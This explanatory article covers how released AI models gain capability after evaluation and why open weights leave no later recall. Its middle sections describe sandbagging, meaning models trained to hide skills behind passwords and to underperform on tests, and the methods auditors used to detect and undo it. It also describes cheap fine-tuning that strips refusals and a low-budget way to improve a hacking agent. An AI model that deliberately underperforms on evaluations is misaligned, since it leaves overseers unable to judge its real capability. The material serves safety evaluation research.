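# How released AI models can cross dangerous capability thresholds after their evaluation

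## Release, testing and the argument for a late crossing

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can become more capable after its developer has tested and released it, as people write better instructions for it, connect it to other software, give it more computing time or train it further. With enough of these changes, a model that was too weak to be dangerous at release may become able to help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Researchers on AI risk ask whether a released model can reach a dangerous level of ability this way, and whether anyone could still do something about it by then.

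The models are neural networks, mostly ones that read and write text. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can then run the model, so companies that don't release their weights guard them closely. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed training its next model from November to January partly to improve the safeguards around its weights.

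With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and users send in requests through a website or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). The developer sees the traffic and can filter it, close an account or switch the model off. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on, and the developer sees none of this.

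### One model, one task, five setups

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free program for reading image files and wants to know whether it has a security flaw. She asks a model whose training is complete.

At first she has only a prompt, the text that goes into the model. She pastes in one file of code and asks whether anything is wrong with it. A bare question tends to get a quick, general answer. A better prompt names the kind of flaw to look for, includes a worked example and asks for the reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). Even then, the model has only the pasted file to work from and no way to check its answer.

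Next she adds tools. Her software treats certain lines of the model's output as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back as input. The model can search the whole program, run it on a damaged image and read the error message.

So far she has read each reply and decided what comes next. A scaffold (or harness), an ordinary program around the model, takes over that job. It prompts the model for a plan, has it carry out the plan step by step, and saves notes when the record grows too long for the model's input. It can also start twenty copies of the model on twenty parts of the code, and another to check their reports.

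In the fourth setup she changes only the running time. The scaffold works for two days instead of ten minutes, makes several hundred attempts on each part of the code and keeps those that actually crash the program. She has added inference compute, the computation used to run a model on a task. People often count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

Last, she fine-tunes the model by training it further on a few thousand old flaws and their repairs, a tiny amount compared with the original training data. This is the only one of the five setups that changes the weights. She can fine-tune a hosted model only if the developer offers that as a service, but she can fine-tune an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

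The example is invented, and the size of each gain would vary with the task and the model, but no one in it trained a new model. Additions like these are called post-training enhancements. A model's effective capability is roughly what it can do with the best enhancements a given person has at a given date. When testers use the same methods to make a model show what it can do, this is called elicitation.

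### Testing against a threshold

Before release, developers run evaluations, sets of tasks that indicate how much a model could contribute to some serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one company's process. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has reached the dangerous level, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.

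OpenAI's testers try to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, the strongest settings and the best scaffolds available at the time, and they are supposed to fine-tune it if the company plans to publish the weights. By late 2026 the company had divided the path to release into research, use by its own staff and use by the public, with a safety review before each step forward. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

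A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that serious harm becomes possible without added protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) concerns AI systems "with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering would count as such a background. Anthropic plans to maintain protections for models at this level, including classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), controls on who may bypass them, and security against the theft of weights.

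That threshold describes a person and what that person does, and it includes no test score. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Someone therefore always has to judge whether a model's scores mean that it has.

OpenAI works with two levels. OpenAI describes High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open routes without precedent. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. One way to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so in that case the threshold applies to the model together with its tools. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*,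 which appeared in September 2026, the company judged for the first time that one of its models had reached this level. The wording of the framework may change: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. (Hugging Face is a site where developers share models.)

Thresholds have also shaped legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on company frameworks of this kind.

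### The argument

A developer compares a model with a threshold at one date, using the enhancements available at the time, and people go on using the model for years. The argument for a late crossing starts from these two facts and has five premises.

1. A released model's effective capability can rise although nobody trains a new model.
2. Tests before release do not fix how far it will rise.
3. Nobody need observe the moment at which it passes a threshold.
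4. Nobody can withdraw open weights.
5. The crossing still matters when it comes, despite newer models and better defences.

The conclusion is that deciding whether to release a model with open weights may be the last chance to prevent the harm, and that the developer makes this decision before anyone can measure the danger.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model crosses the threshold if it can solve 60 out of 100 tasks. Before release, testers get it to solve 35, and the developer publishes the weights. Eight months later, a better scaffold, free to download, raises the score to 48. A small group then fine-tunes the model for its own purposes, and the new version would solve 63. The group has no reason to run the test, so nobody learns that the model has crossed the threshold. Even if somebody did, the developer couldn't recall the weights, because copies would remain on thousands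 of disks.

By that time the newest models may solve 90 tasks, and defenders may have used them to repair much of the software that the 63-task model could attack. The crossing then matters only if it adds some harm that the newer models have not already made possible and the repairs have not prevented. This added harm is usually called marginal risk.

The premises are easier to tell apart if we consider what would follow if each were false. If released models never improved, a sound test on the day of release would show whether a model would ever cross the threshold. If they improved by a predictable amount, the developer could release only models that fell short of the threshold by more than the expected gain. If someone were certain to notice the crossing, governments and companies could at least warn likely targets and strengthen defences in time. If the developer could recall every copy,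 it could release the model first and withdraw it if it later proved dangerous. And if the marginal risk were close to zero by the time the model crossed the threshold, there would be little reason to recall it.

The later gains and the limits of the tests together imply the first half of the conclusion, that the developer decides before anyone can measure the danger. The second half, that this decision may be the last chance, also depends on open weights being permanent and on the crossing still doing harm. An unnoticed crossing is worse because defenders get no warning, but with open weights, the developer can't take the model back even if someone notices the crossing.

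The developer of a hosted model can switch it off at any time, but only helps prevent harm if it learns in time that it should. The argument therefore applies to hosted models in a weaker form, because the developer can withdraw the model but may not notice that it has crossed a threshold. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't recall the stolen copies either.

The "may" in the conclusion is also deliberate, since the five premises describe what can happen to a model, not how likely it is. One can accept all of them and still think that most released models will never come near a threshold.

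### Origins in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out much of the reasoning. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research centres. They proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own.

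They did not expect tests before deployment to be enough, and gave two reasons to continue testing afterwards. Users might find applications or ways of prompting that nobody had foreseen, and the developer might update the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it access to more tools. They proposed "continuous deployment review", in which the developer watches how people use the model, designs new evaluations in response, and can adjust or end the deployment at any time. They also wanted deployment to be gradual, with wider exposure only as evidence of safety built up.

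Shevlane and colleagues listed "capability overhang" among the limits of evaluation, meaning that a model can have abilities the research community has not yet discovered. Their example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting could raise its performance significantly. Another limit was that a model might one day use later models as tools, and testers cannot connect it to those beforehand. They also saw a risk in testing itself, because elicitation techniques, once public, could help a malicious user get dangerous abilities out of similar models.

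Shevlane and colleagues mostly had hosted access in mind. Their examples of deployment are a product and an API, and a developer can adjust or end a deployment only while it controls the weights. The argument for a late crossing applies their reasons for continued review to models whose weights the developer no longer controls. In related work by others that year, a survey estimated how much post-training enhancements improve models, and *Deployment Corrections* examined what a developer can do once a deployed model proves dangerous.

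Developers soon met the problem in practice. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", which was room for its models to grow in scale between one round of tests and the next danger level. In an October 2024 review, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N (drawing many answers and keeping the best one). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result.

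OpenAI went further in its 2025 framework, writing that it regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It promised to track those techniques and repeat its evaluations as needed, and it listed the release of weights among the changes to an existing model that can call for a new review. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its models in public use at the time, including those released long before.

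## What effective capability means

To compare a model's effective capability with a threshold, we need a number. Start with a fixed set of tasks, say 100 programs with one security flaw in each. A setup is a complete recipe for running a model on them: the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the inference compute per task and any fine-tuning. Write $p(M,s)$ for the share of the tasks that model $M$ solves under setup $s$. At date $t$, an actor $a$ with budget $b$ can put together some setups but not others. If $S(a,b,t)$ is the collection of setups within the actor's reach, effective capability is the best success rate in it:

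$$C(M,a,b,t)=\max_{s\,\in\,S(a,b,t)} p(M,s)$$

The budget has to cover everything, including the hours spent looking for a good prompt. Otherwise, every possible prompt would count as within budget.

Effective capability therefore depends on the model, who is using it and when. An intelligence agency and a student with one graphics card can get very different results from identical copies of the weights. A claim such as "this model is at 40%" is incomplete without the user, their budget and the date.

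With open weights, the number can't fall as long as the weights and methods stay available, the budget buys at least as much as before, and the tasks stay the same. A setup that worked in March still works in September, and adding new setups can't lower the maximum of the collection. If defenders repair the 100 programs, attackers will succeed less often, but only because the task has changed. The number can fall for a hosted model, because its developer can remove setups by switching off fine-tuning or adding a filter.

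Success is also stronger evidence about effective capability than failure. If one setup solves 40 of the 100 tasks, effective capability is at least about 40% for anyone with the resources to run that setup. Fifty failed setups are evidence only about those fifty, and an untested one could still succeed. The 40% may itself be too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so a careful tester would run the best setup again on fresh tasks.

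### One model at three dates

The table gives invented scores for one open-weight model, with the actor's budget held fixed. Each cell shows the best score from that type of setup with the methods available at the time. The capability threshold is 45%.

| Setup | At release | 8 months later | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21% | 24% | 24% |
| Prompt and tools | 30% | 32% | 33% |
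| Scaffold with tools | 34% | 41% | 44% |
| Scaffold with tools, model fine-tuned | 38% | 43% | 52% |
| **Effective capability** | **38%** | **43%** | **52%** |

Suppose the developer's testers tried everything except fine-tuning and reported 34%. The elicitation gap, the difference between what an evaluation measured and the effective capability, was then 4 points on the day of release. If nobody tests the model again, the gap is 18 points sixteen months later. Writing $m$ for the measured score, and $C_0$ and $C_t$ for effective capability at release and at the later date, we can split it in two:

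$$C_t-m=(C_0-m)+(C_t-C_0)$$

Here the 18 points split into 4 and 14. The testers could have found the 4 points with a fine-tuning method that was already public, so if someone else finds them in the third month, that is a late discovery. The other 14 points are a late gain. They come from methods that did not exist at release, so the testers could not have found them then. If the bottom left score had been 47% instead of 38%, the model would have been over the threshold from the start, and finding this out later would have been a late discovery.

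Effective capability also depends on who is using the model. Someone who can't fine-tune it gets at most 44% in the last column, so after sixteen months the model has crossed the threshold only for people who can.

Chain-of-thought prompting shows that a late gain can be hard to distinguish from a late discovery. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have typed such a prompt months before researchers showed how much it helped. The improvement was a late discovery if a competent tester could have found the prompt by trial and error within the budget, and a late gain if finding it took a research advance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a different test, under which a model "possesses" a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the capability is "hidden" from anyone who does not know the prompt. By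 that definition, GPT-3 would have possessed the ability even before anyone knew the prompt. The definition suits a question about the model alone, but it deliberately leaves out abilities that a user with the weights could bring out by fine-tuning. Anyone making a decision about open weights has to include those abilities.

### How papers report their setups

Working out an elicitation gap requires knowing which setup produced the measured score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited how often academic papers report that setup. It traces the idea of an elicitation gap to three organisations that test models: Apollo Research (which calls it the "evals gap"), METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

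They searched a database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They could extract the full text of about a quarter of these. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of the 524 full-text papers on such models, 21% reported whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Only 18% gave the date of the test, while 72% described their prompting strategy. Of 3,052 papers, 36, or 1.2%, reported every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from the first months of 2026.

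In about half of the abstracts, the conclusion was about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. When a reader learns from such an abstract that AI cannot do something, the evidence is only a lower bound on what one model can do, measured under an unknown setup.

A language model coded the papers, although Gringras and Salahshoor checked a sample of its coding against human coders. They didn't rerun any of the evaluations, so we can't tell from the audit how many results would change under a better setup. An evaluation may have used good settings even if the paper doesn't report them.

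Their illustration of how weak settings add up needs more caution. They start with a public score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and remove advantages one at a time until the score falls to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also swaps the model for an older one, as they acknowledge. An elicitation gap is the difference in performance between setups of a single model, so the exercise doesn't measure one.

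### What should not count

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Refusals lower a model's test score without lowering its ability, so removing them reveals what the model could already do. Anyone with open weights can train the refusals away, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 in which this took very little data. Setups without refusals are therefore available on the day of release, and a low score on a test where the model often refused is not evidence of low effective capability. With a hosted model, refusals and filters do limit what a user gets, and a new trick for evading them widens the user's access. But the trick doesn't make the model more capable, so a test against a capability threshold should use a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's does.

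A successor model doesn't count either, because a better model trained from scratch is a different $M$ and leaves the old weights as capable as they were. The new model can still cause a late gain in the old one, for instance by writing a better scaffold or good training examples for it.

A scaffold can also contain the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary effectively supplies the capability. The same can happen in fine-tuning. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most then won nearly every time. Their opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the moves. Evaluators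 can check for this by changing the opponent, or more generally by using fresh tasks whose answers the setup can't contain. They can also put a much weaker model into the same scaffold. If the score hardly drops, the high score came from the scaffold rather than the model.

A weak model can also look strong by consulting a stronger one. Suppose an old open-weight model solves 20% of a set of tasks alone and 70% when its scaffold lets it send questions to a newer model. If the newer model solves 70% by itself, the old one has added nothing. An evaluation should credit the old model only with tasks that the pair solves and the newer model doesn't solve alone. There may be some, for example if the newer model refuses a whole task but answers harmless-looking parts of it.

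In all these cases the actor does get the higher score, and anyone defending against that actor should care about it. But the increase comes from the dictionary or the stronger model, so withholding the weak model's weights would not have prevented much.

### Models with a hidden skill

Nobody can check how much of an ordinary model's ability a test has missed, because the true ability is unknown. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a known skill that stayed hidden without a password. They trained a capable model to answer well when the password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

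For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the score stayed well below the password level, however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model produces answers, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This recovered most of the programming skill, but it worked poorly for mathematics when the imitated model was so bad that there were hardly any right answers to reinforce.

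All these locks came from fine-tuning, which may be easy to undo. In a small experiment with toy models, Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock in from the start of training. Recovering the locked capability then took two to four times as much data but still succeeded.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the exercise adversarial. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on some tests (called sandbagging). A second team had to find out which ones. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal states, it classified one of the five correctly. When it was also allowed to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. Different prompts raised and lowered the scores of both honest and sandbagging models.

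Recovering the hidden skill was much easier than detecting that it was hidden. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the same test restored the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. For one of them, the team ran out of time to try this during the game and got the result only afterward. Training against refusals recovered none of the hidden performance, so a model that doesn't refuse can still score far below its ability.

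Newer work tries to recover hidden capabilities without changing the model's weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) starts from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). According to Le and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered hidden skills in that earlier study, but steering failed. Steering nudges a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Le and colleagues instead set the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. On three locked models that Hofstätter's group had published, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

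The edits of Le and colleagues failed on one kind of lock, which is made with a method called circuit breaking. This method trains the model's internal states, and not only its answers, to differ when the password is missing. On these locked models, the edits did not even restore coherent text.

The high recovery rates for the password locks depend on knowing the password, because Le and colleagues took the honest value from the same model running with it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password has no need for elicitation. Without using the password, that study writes the opening words of the model's answer for it, which recovers part of the skill and gives a rough picture of honest behaviour. Le and colleagues note that a few honest examples can also serve as the reference,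 but a real evaluator would still have to obtain them.

These experiments are good evidence that prompting alone can miss a large ability and that a little fine-tuning often reveals it, but much weaker evidence that a skill is absent when fine-tuning fails to reveal it. This is because the researchers knew in each case that the model had the skill, and they had correct answers to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such answers may not exist once a model can do things that human demonstrators can't. Taylor and colleagues add that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in some other way.

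### Eliciting or teaching

One of the sandbagging models in Taylor's game underperformed on hacking exercises. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised it by about 35, so the training evidently did more than undo the lock. Some honest models also gained around 10 points on other tests from the same kind of training. It is unclear whether the demonstration brought out a skill these models already had or taught them a new one.

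The scores can't settle this. A model that has a skill but doesn't show it and a model that lacks the skill may start from the same score, and both may improve with training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much the training data had to tell the model. Before each training example, they record how surprised the model is by the right answer, in bits. An answer that it considers certain costs nothing, and one that it gives a chance of one in four costs 2 bits. After training they measure the average surprise that remains on new examples and subtract it:

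$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the surprise at answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, computed with the weights from just before that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average surprise of the finished model. The sum is the amount of information about the task that has passed from the data into the weights.

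Two hypothetical models are each trained on 1,000 four-way multiple-choice questions. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits. The first model's surprise drops to 0.2 after five questions, so its total excess over that final level is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second model's surprise declines steadily over all 1,000 questions, so its excess averages 0.9 bits and totals 900. Tests before and after training would show no difference between the models, but the first looks like a case of eliciting and the second like teaching.

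Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy examples, and refer to a companion paper for empirical results. They also warn that a model can improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format, and that this could look like a new capability.

People who train models disagree about which of the two is more common. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from the time of Claude 3.7, argues that training after the initial phase mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour already in the model. Its evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can achieve more than training on millions of worked solutions. The essay grants that later training can also teach new skills, and that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

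There may be no sharp boundary between eliciting a capability and teaching one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model during fine-tuning on a medical catalogue that gives each sign of disease a code. The model already held information about some codes but could not reliably produce it, and this latent knowledge was the best predictor of which codes it learned fastest. The paper's explanation, which it presents as speculative, is that fine-tuning strengthens weak associations the model already has. That would be partly eliciting and partly teaching.

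Effective capability includes both elicited and taught skills, since an attacker gains as much from either. Donoway and colleagues note that someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent skill with very little data and computing. Teaching a new skill takes more information, but the amount is easier to predict. Under the definition, a latent skill is therefore within reach of actors with much smaller budgets.

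### When a modified model is a new model

After enough further training, a model is no longer meaningfully the same model. If someone started from the published weights and then spent as much on training as the original developer had, the new abilities would have little to do with the release. Facts about neural networks don't determine where to draw the line between a modified model and a new one, but the European Union needed one for legal reasons.

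Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The law firm Freshfields summarises the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

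For a model that took $3\times10^{25}$ operations to train, the threshold would therefore be $10^{25}$. A group that fine-tunes it with a thousandth of the original computation is far below that and, in the European Commission's view, has not become a provider. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes the threshold as high and expects modifiers to reach it only in exceptional circumstances. The duties of those who do reach it cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

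The European Commission's (2025) guidelines treat the original developer differently. They count everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, even after release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the model's life. Providers must also track total training computation, because further training after release can push a model past the $10^{25}$ operations at which the law presumes it to be among the most capable.

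The share of the original training computation that a modification uses is easy to calculate, but it poorly predicts the modification's effect. In the password experiments, a single demonstration could restore most of a hidden skill using a trivial fraction of the original computation. When considering whether a model crosses a threshold after its evaluation, a fine-tuned version far below the one-third line is therefore best treated as the released model under another setup, so that its abilities count towards the effective capability of the developer's published weights.

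## Gains from prompts, tools, scaffolds and extra inference compute

A user can raise a released model's effective capability without changing its weights by writing a better prompt, adding tools, building a better scaffold or using more inference compute. These methods work because the weights fix only one calculation, which gives every possible next token a probability based on the input text. The user controls the input text, how many times the calculation runs and what happens to the output.

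If a prompt contains two carefully solved problems, the model is more likely to continue with a careful solution to a third. Chain-of-thought prompting also lets the model do more computation before it answers. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can do little for a one-word answer. When it writes out intermediate results first, they become part of its input and it can build on them.

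Tools can give a model information it lacks and help with tasks it does badly. With a calculator, it can multiply long numbers correctly, and with a search engine, it can find facts from after its training ended.

A scaffold mostly helps with long tasks, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing the task is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If a scaffold tests every step and retries it once after a failure, and if the test catches every mistake and the second try is independent of the first, a step fails only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of finishing rises to $0.9975^{20}$, or about 95%, although the model is no more accurate on any single try.

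Besides saving notes, many scaffolds shorten the record of a long task by compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest use of extra inference compute is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 2% and $k$ = 100, this is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Thirty-five attempts give a slightly better than even chance. A tester who makes one attempt would therefore probably fail at a task that someone making a hundred attempts would probably complete.

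The formula assumes independent attempts, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The average score from one run through a set of tasks also doesn't show whether more attempts would help. Suppose a model solves 2 out of 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, a hundred attempts at each would solve about 87. If it always solves the same two and can't solve the other 98, a hundred attempts at each would still solve two.

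The user also needs a way to recognise success. A hundred attempts with a 2% success rate produce two right answers on average, but that doesn't help a user who can't tell which ones are right. Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. A program that approves every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones would approve about two right answers and five wrong ones.

Programming tasks often come with tests that reliably show whether a program works. The decisive check on a laboratory procedure is to carry it out, which takes time and materials for every candidate. Large gains from repeated attempts at programming tasks are therefore weak evidence that biology tasks would show similar gains.

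### Compute-equivalent gain

Twelve extra points on a mathematics test may represent more progress than twelve on a test of general knowledge, or less. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as an enhancement. They define it in four steps:

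1. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its performance $p$ without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance $p^*$ with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

The definition assumes that developers use compute as efficiently as possible in both cases, so $C$ is the least compute needed to reach performance $p$.

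Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and each doubling of training compute adds 5 points. A new scaffold raises the score to 52%. Getting the same 12-point gain from more training compute alone would take 12/5 = 2.4 doublings, so the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is $2^{2.4}$, or about 5.3.

The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how much ordinary training helps with the task. If each doubling of training compute added only 1 point, the same 12 points would be a gain of $2^{12}$, or about 4,000 times. A very large gain can therefore mean that more training compute does little for the task, rather than that the enhancement greatly improved the model.

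Davidson and colleagues collected published results on five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned by its developers to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests is more than 20.

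Some of their other estimates were:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Web browser | over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | about 0.01% | 1 |
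| Scaffold with planning and memory | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5. Those that required fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute for it. At the time, GPT-4's training compute had cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% would have been about $500,000. Davidson and colleagues concluded that far more people could improve an advanced model than could train one.

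They had little confidence in any single estimate and thought the estimates were informative only when taken together. They also warned that the gains were often confined to one domain, whereas more training compute improves a model at most things. A model with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 in mathematics is therefore not as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute. They did not know how much several enhancements would add when combined, or whether the gains would grow or shrink with larger models. Some techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, had helped large models more than small ones.

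The published record is probably also biased toward techniques that work, because researchers have more reason to write them up. The estimates compare a model with and without an enhancement, whether or not the enhancement existed when the model was released, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement became possible only after release.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024 METR measured how much enhancements improved one model's scores on a fixed set of 195 tasks. The tasks fell into 12 families, such as writing small programs, repairing broken servers, answering research questions with a web browser and making rough numerical estimates. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

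METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The version straight from initial training solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. OpenAI's further training therefore added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. But the developer itself did this training, which changed the model's weights.

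METR then kept the June 2023 version fixed and improved the scaffold. It changed the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of about 6 points either way, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two scaffolds that METR adapted from public projects did noticeably worse than its own simple one.

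METR's scaffolds roughly followed its own progress over the preceding year, so the second part of the experiment comes close to tracking a frozen model over time. About a year of scaffold development by a skilled team added perhaps 8 points to the same weights. METR tentatively concluded that dramatically raising a model's capability level isn't easy once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act in steps.

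METR also expected that substantial further gains were possible, because it had tried only a limited selection of techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, to which OpenAI may have paid less attention in training. However, METR had chosen tasks partly because their difficulty would show differences between its agents, which may have exaggerated the gains.

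METR's results and the large gains in the 2023 survey count different things, which is why they seem to conflict. One enhancement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed was InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. They put its compute-equivalent gain at over 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. OpenAI had already given GPT-4 this kind of training before METR started on its scaffolds. The step from 5% to 30% is therefore the same kind of gain as the survey's large ones, while the step from 30% to 38% is what outsiders could add afterward.

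### Small budgets and large ones

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent (a model together with its scaffold) on a very small budget. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and was tested on exercises from a competition for high-school students. The solution to each exercise is a hidden text, so success is easy to recognise. On 36 test exercises, the basic agent had an average success rate of 58% in a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, the best method raised the rate to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, for less than $36 in computing time.

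The study compared five ways to improve an agent. The agent could make more attempts, take more steps per attempt, rewrite its own prompt after each failure, redesign its scaffold, or train further on its own successful attempts, which changes the model's weights. Within the small budget, rewriting the prompt worked best and was more efficient than repeating the same attempt. Adding more steps had diminishing returns, partly because the agent tended to get stuck issuing the same command. The agent improved without help from a human expert or a stronger model.

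To estimate the effect of repeated attempts, Wei and colleagues ran each exercise 12 times. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ runs contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model succeeds in one of 12 runs of an exercise, its chance of at least one success is 1/12 with one attempt and 1/2 with six. Testers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

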